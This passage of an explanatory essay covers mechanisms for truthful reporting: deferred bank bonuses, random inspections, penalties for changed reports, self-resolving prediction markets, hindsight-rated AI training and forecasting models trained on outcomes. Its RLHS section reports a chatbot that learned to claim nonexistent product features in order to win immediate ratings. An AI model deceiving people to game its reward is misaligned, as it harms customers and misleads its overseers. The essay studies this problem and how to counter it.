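In this example the employer should pay the whole bonus on a single date. Each possible date has a fixed cost per unit of deterrence, so it costs least to pay everything on the cheapest date. A second date can help only if the employer must also make the job attractive enough to stop the employee from going elsewhere. The employer then has two requirements to meet, one for the total value of the pay and one for deterrence, and never needs more than two dates to meet both at the lowest cost. As Hoffmann and colleagues explain, two dates may be useful when evidence arrives in bursts. An early payment could make the job attractive, while a later one depends on the best evidence. Employees who dislike risk should receive payments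 on more dates, and the standard for earning them should rise over time.

The employer must be able to commit to delaying the bonus. Once the surveyor has done the work, she would accept a smaller sum now instead of the bonus later, and the employer would save money by agreeing. If she expects this, the bonus no longer deters her.

### Bonuses for bankers

Regulators imposed such delays on banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) recount in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, adopted principles for pay in 2009. By 2019, they write, EU rules for key bank employees included a minimum deferral of three years and clawback for seven. Clawback means the employer takes back pay the employee has already received. The rules affected 1,641 people at Barclays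 alone.

Three years would often be too short a time to withhold an auditor's pay, since official findings can take six years or more. Clawback for seven years would cover more cases, but recovering money the auditor has spent is harder than withholding it.

In the published version of their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) find that a moderate compulsory delay reliably makes bank managers take more care over risk only if they have good enough alternatives to the job. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information arrives. In their model, a very long delay always backfires, probably because it works like a tax on motivating managers, so the bank settles for less care. These results are theoretical, so they don't establish how much the three-year rule changed bankers' behaviour.

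### Checks that nobody can predict

Pay that depends on results can't deter a lie about a defect under a concrete floor if nobody ever opens the floor. The neighbourhood could instead open a random share of the floors the surveyor has passed, soon after each survey. If this always exposes a lie, that share is the detection rate, q. At her discount factor of 0.89, the neighbourhood must open one floor in eight to deter her when g = 1, and half of them when g = 4. It must also choose the floors after she has reported, or she could lie about all the others. KPMG's American firm undermined this kind of check when it obtained leaked information about inspections of its audits.

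Inspectors must also decide whether to announce their visits. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a firm that profits from its reputation for quality. The firm's effort affects quality gradually, and only inspections reveal what the quality is. If the firm knows the inspection dates, it can neglect quality after one visit and improve it just before the next, which they call "window dressing".

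A schedule must be tight enough to motivate the firm just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away, so it is tighter than necessary at all other times. With random visits at a constant rate, the next one is always equally close on average. Suppose the effect of today's effort on the firm's future profits fades at 50% a year, and the firm keeps working only if the prospect of the next inspection is always worth at least half as much as an immediate one. Scheduled visits would then be needed every 1.4 years. Random visits once every two years on average would be enough, with nearly a third fewer inspections.

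Scheduled visits are better when the inspector mainly wants information. A random visit might come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If both incentives and information matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can be to leave firms alone for a fixed time after a visit, then inspect some as soon as that time ends and the rest at random times.

In a field experiment, American companies that received random safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries than companies without inspections. This is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that random inspections work better than scheduled ones.

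Other assumptions can favour scheduled inspections. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball (2023) finds that, in a long project, periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random inspections if it mainly delays breakdowns. A surveyor's honesty mostly prevents unpleasant surprises, so her case looks more like the second. But in *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that scheduled inspections achieve maximum compliance when the agent is also expected to report its own failures.

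Whoever pays for random checks may be tempted to skip them, because buyers who are convinced that the threat of a check keeps the surveyor honest don't want to pay for opening a floor. Varas and colleagues assume that the inspector can commit to a policy, and suggest that an inspector who deals with many firms could commit to inspecting a fixed share of them each period.

### Penalties for changing one's story

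Listeners can sometimes check a report against the same adviser's earlier reports. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to households with solar panels. The electricity company wants to charge them for all the power they use, but the meter subtracts what the panels produce. Each household therefore reports its total use, which can't be lower than the meter reading.

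The household pays for the amount it reports, plus a penalty rate times any change from its previous report. In the simplest case, the meter shows the true total with probability p* in each round and shows zero otherwise. A household that reports zero until the meter first shows the true total must then report that total and pay a penalty for the change.

Measure everything in honest bills for one round. Over T rounds, this strategy saves an average of (1 − p*)(1 − (1 − p*)^T)/p* bills. The household pays the penalty if the truth is hidden in the first round and shows later, which has probability (1 − p*)(1 − (1 − p*)^(T−1)). Dividing the saving by this probability gives the lowest penalty rate that keeps the household honest:

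(1 − (1 − p*)^T)/(p* − p*(1 − p*)^(T−1)).

| Number of rounds (T) | Penalty rate if p* = 0.5 | Penalty rate if p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| Very many | 2 | 10 |

A longer relationship lowers the required penalty rate at first, because the truth has more chances to come out. But the rate never falls below 1/p*, so the penalty has to be very large if the truth seldom comes out.

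The method depends on the true value staying constant. At a penalty rate of 10.6, an honest household whose consumption rose by 10% would pay a penalty larger than its whole normal bill. It would do better to repeat last month's figure, so the penalty could lead it to lie. Wu and colleagues argue that many households and industrial sites use a fairly constant amount of electricity, and they extend the method to consumption that varies within a known range, but a company's sales or a patient's health can change much more.

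The penalty also discourages confessions. A household that has lied once does best to keep lying until the meter exposes the lie, because correcting the figure would trigger the penalty at once. An adviser who regrets a false report would have the same reason to stand by it.

When the meter can show any part of the true total, no finite penalty makes the household completely honest, but a penalty can make it partly honest. If every reading between zero and the true total is equally likely, a penalty rate of 10.6 over ten rounds is enough to make the household report at least 90% of its consumption, and a rate of 2.0 is enough to make it report at least half.

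### Paying for agreement with later reports

People need answers to some questions years before anyone can know the truth, and other questions never get a definite answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying people according to what a later, better-informed participant believes.

Suppose that a town wants to know whether a bridge will last 50 years. Engineers arrive one at a time, see all the earlier estimates, and give their own probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few engineers receive a flat fee, and each of the others receives

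r × ln(x/y) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

where x is the engineer's own estimate, y is the one before it, and r is the final estimate. An engineer who raises the estimate from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80%, and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%.

The engineer therefore wants to predict the final estimate. If enough others with independent evidence come later, that estimate is a good substitute for the truth, and an early report has little influence on it. The engineer's best prediction is then their own honest belief. The last few engineers receive a flat fee because they would have too much influence on the final estimate.

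Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if everyone has the same prior beliefs, reasons perfectly, and has evidence that is independent given the truth. The last condition fails if, say, all the engineers rely on the same faulty stress test. An engineer who spotted the fault but expected nobody else to accept the correction would lose money by reporting it.

There are also dishonest equilibria. If everybody repeats the opening estimate, nobody earns anything, but nobody can gain by changing it alone. If everybody swaps the meanings of yes and no, they earn as much as they would by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible.

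A group of engineers that shared its earnings could earn much more by agreeing on a false report. The payments depend only on how far the group moves the estimate and where it ends. If the honest evidence supports 70%, moving there from 50% earns the group 0.08 in total. If the engineers agree to report 99% whatever the evidence, they earn 0.64, almost eight times as much. The last few engineers lose nothing by joining in, because their fee is fixed. Copies of the same AI model could all make the same error without any agreement.

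There is little evidence from practice. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments and note that tests of related methods have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and compares a market settled on its own prices to a bubble. It describes a market where traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and whose predictions were correct for 75% of the outcomes. The researchers paid the traders according to final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their success is no evidence that settling a market on its own prices works.

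*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that traders also submit the evidence that a language model uses to settle the question. Listeners would then get evidence as well as a probability. But this also lets traders influence the answer that determines their pay, so the payment rules must reward them for submitting all their evidence.

### Showing evaluators the consequences

Developers who train an AI system on human ratings don't have to collect them right after each answer. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the evaluator see a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

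In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of their features, so the customer has to ask about them. For example, the customer may need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. A larger language model plays the customer, chooses a product or buys nothing, and rates the chatbot. In ordinary training, the customer gives the rating straight after the conversation, but in RLHS the customer first learns whether the product met the requirement.

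Liang and colleagues trained small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. They scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features the products didn't have.

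They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose products in ten scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings did not reveal that one of them was misleading its customers. The effect of hindsight training also carried over to a separate set of tests for false statements, where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50. After ordinary training, the average was 0.43.

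The method works because the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by sounding confident. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation therefore gives it no reason to deceive the customer. In the shop, the table of features settles whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such table exists for a drug whose effects take ten years to appear. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the worse of two drugs will do better, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. RLHS can therefore teach a model to be candid about what somebody already knows, but it can't show which drug works better before anyone has run the trial.

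### Training on real outcomes

Developers can also train forecasting models on actual outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. If a model's real estimate of an event's probability is 70%, its expected score under that estimate is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Training on this score therefore rewards the model for reporting its real estimate, even though any single outcome depends partly on luck.

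In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's much stronger o1, and its stated probabilities became much more reliable. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions to train a model that searches for its own evidence. Its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 test questions, it practically tied with the older Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score (0.254 to 0.256), at about 5% of the cost.

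These gains can last beyond the period the training data covers. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the last training outcome dates from December 2023 and the tests begin in May 2025. The larger of the two trained models still forecast better than every frontier model in the comparison.

Using questions that have already been resolved avoids the wait for answers, but it works only if the model has no access to those answers. Afifi and colleagues restricted the model's searches to information published before each question's cutoff date. For a claim that takes ten years to check, developers would need ten-year-old questions and a model whose training data included nothing about the decade since.

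The alternative is to ask about the future and wait. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that records a model's forecasts and assigns the reward once the answer is known. In practice, developers choose questions that resolve quickly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used some questions that resolved within three to seven days. A model that learns from these may become good at predicting next week's news without getting better at judging a drug's effects over ten years.

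A model trained on wrongly recorded outcomes can learn the wrong probabilities. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites an automated system that settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84% to 85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. If 15% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, events with a true chance of 90% will seem to happen only 78% of the time, and a model trained on those records would learn to forecast 78%.

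*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) considers market prices as a substitute for outcomes. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance, which is more informative than a single yes or no and is available before the event. However, a model trained on prices will learn any mistakes that the traders share.

### Claims that a computer can check

An adviser can sometimes restate part of a claim that takes a long time to verify so that a computer can check that part now. For example, the paint manufacturer wanted to know whether a coating would survive a year outdoors. The AI system could replace a plain yes with a conditional claim that gives its reasoning: if the coating loses no more than 0.05% of its remaining thickness each day, at least 83% will be left after a year. The proof checker Lean can verify this conditional claim within seconds.

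The computer can't verify that the coating will wear that slowly. Another program could check whether the assumed rate matches the manufacturer's laboratory data, but only exposure to the weather can show whether the laboratory rate holds outdoors. The manufacturer can still test the assumption early, since it implies that at least 98.5% of the coating should remain after 30 days.

The same division applies to other claims. A computer can verify that a program meets a written specification, but not that the specification covers everything its users need. It can confirm that a cited article exists and contains a quotation, but checking whether the article supports the conclusion is much harder to automate. If an AI system reports that it submitted no forms during a task, a program can search the log for submissions, but finding none confirms the report only if the log is complete.

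Even if the formal statement matches the claim made in words, a dishonest adviser who knows that a computer will check every step can still put the falsehood in an assumption. The manufacturer should therefore use the time it saves by not checking the proof itself to question the 0.05% assumption.
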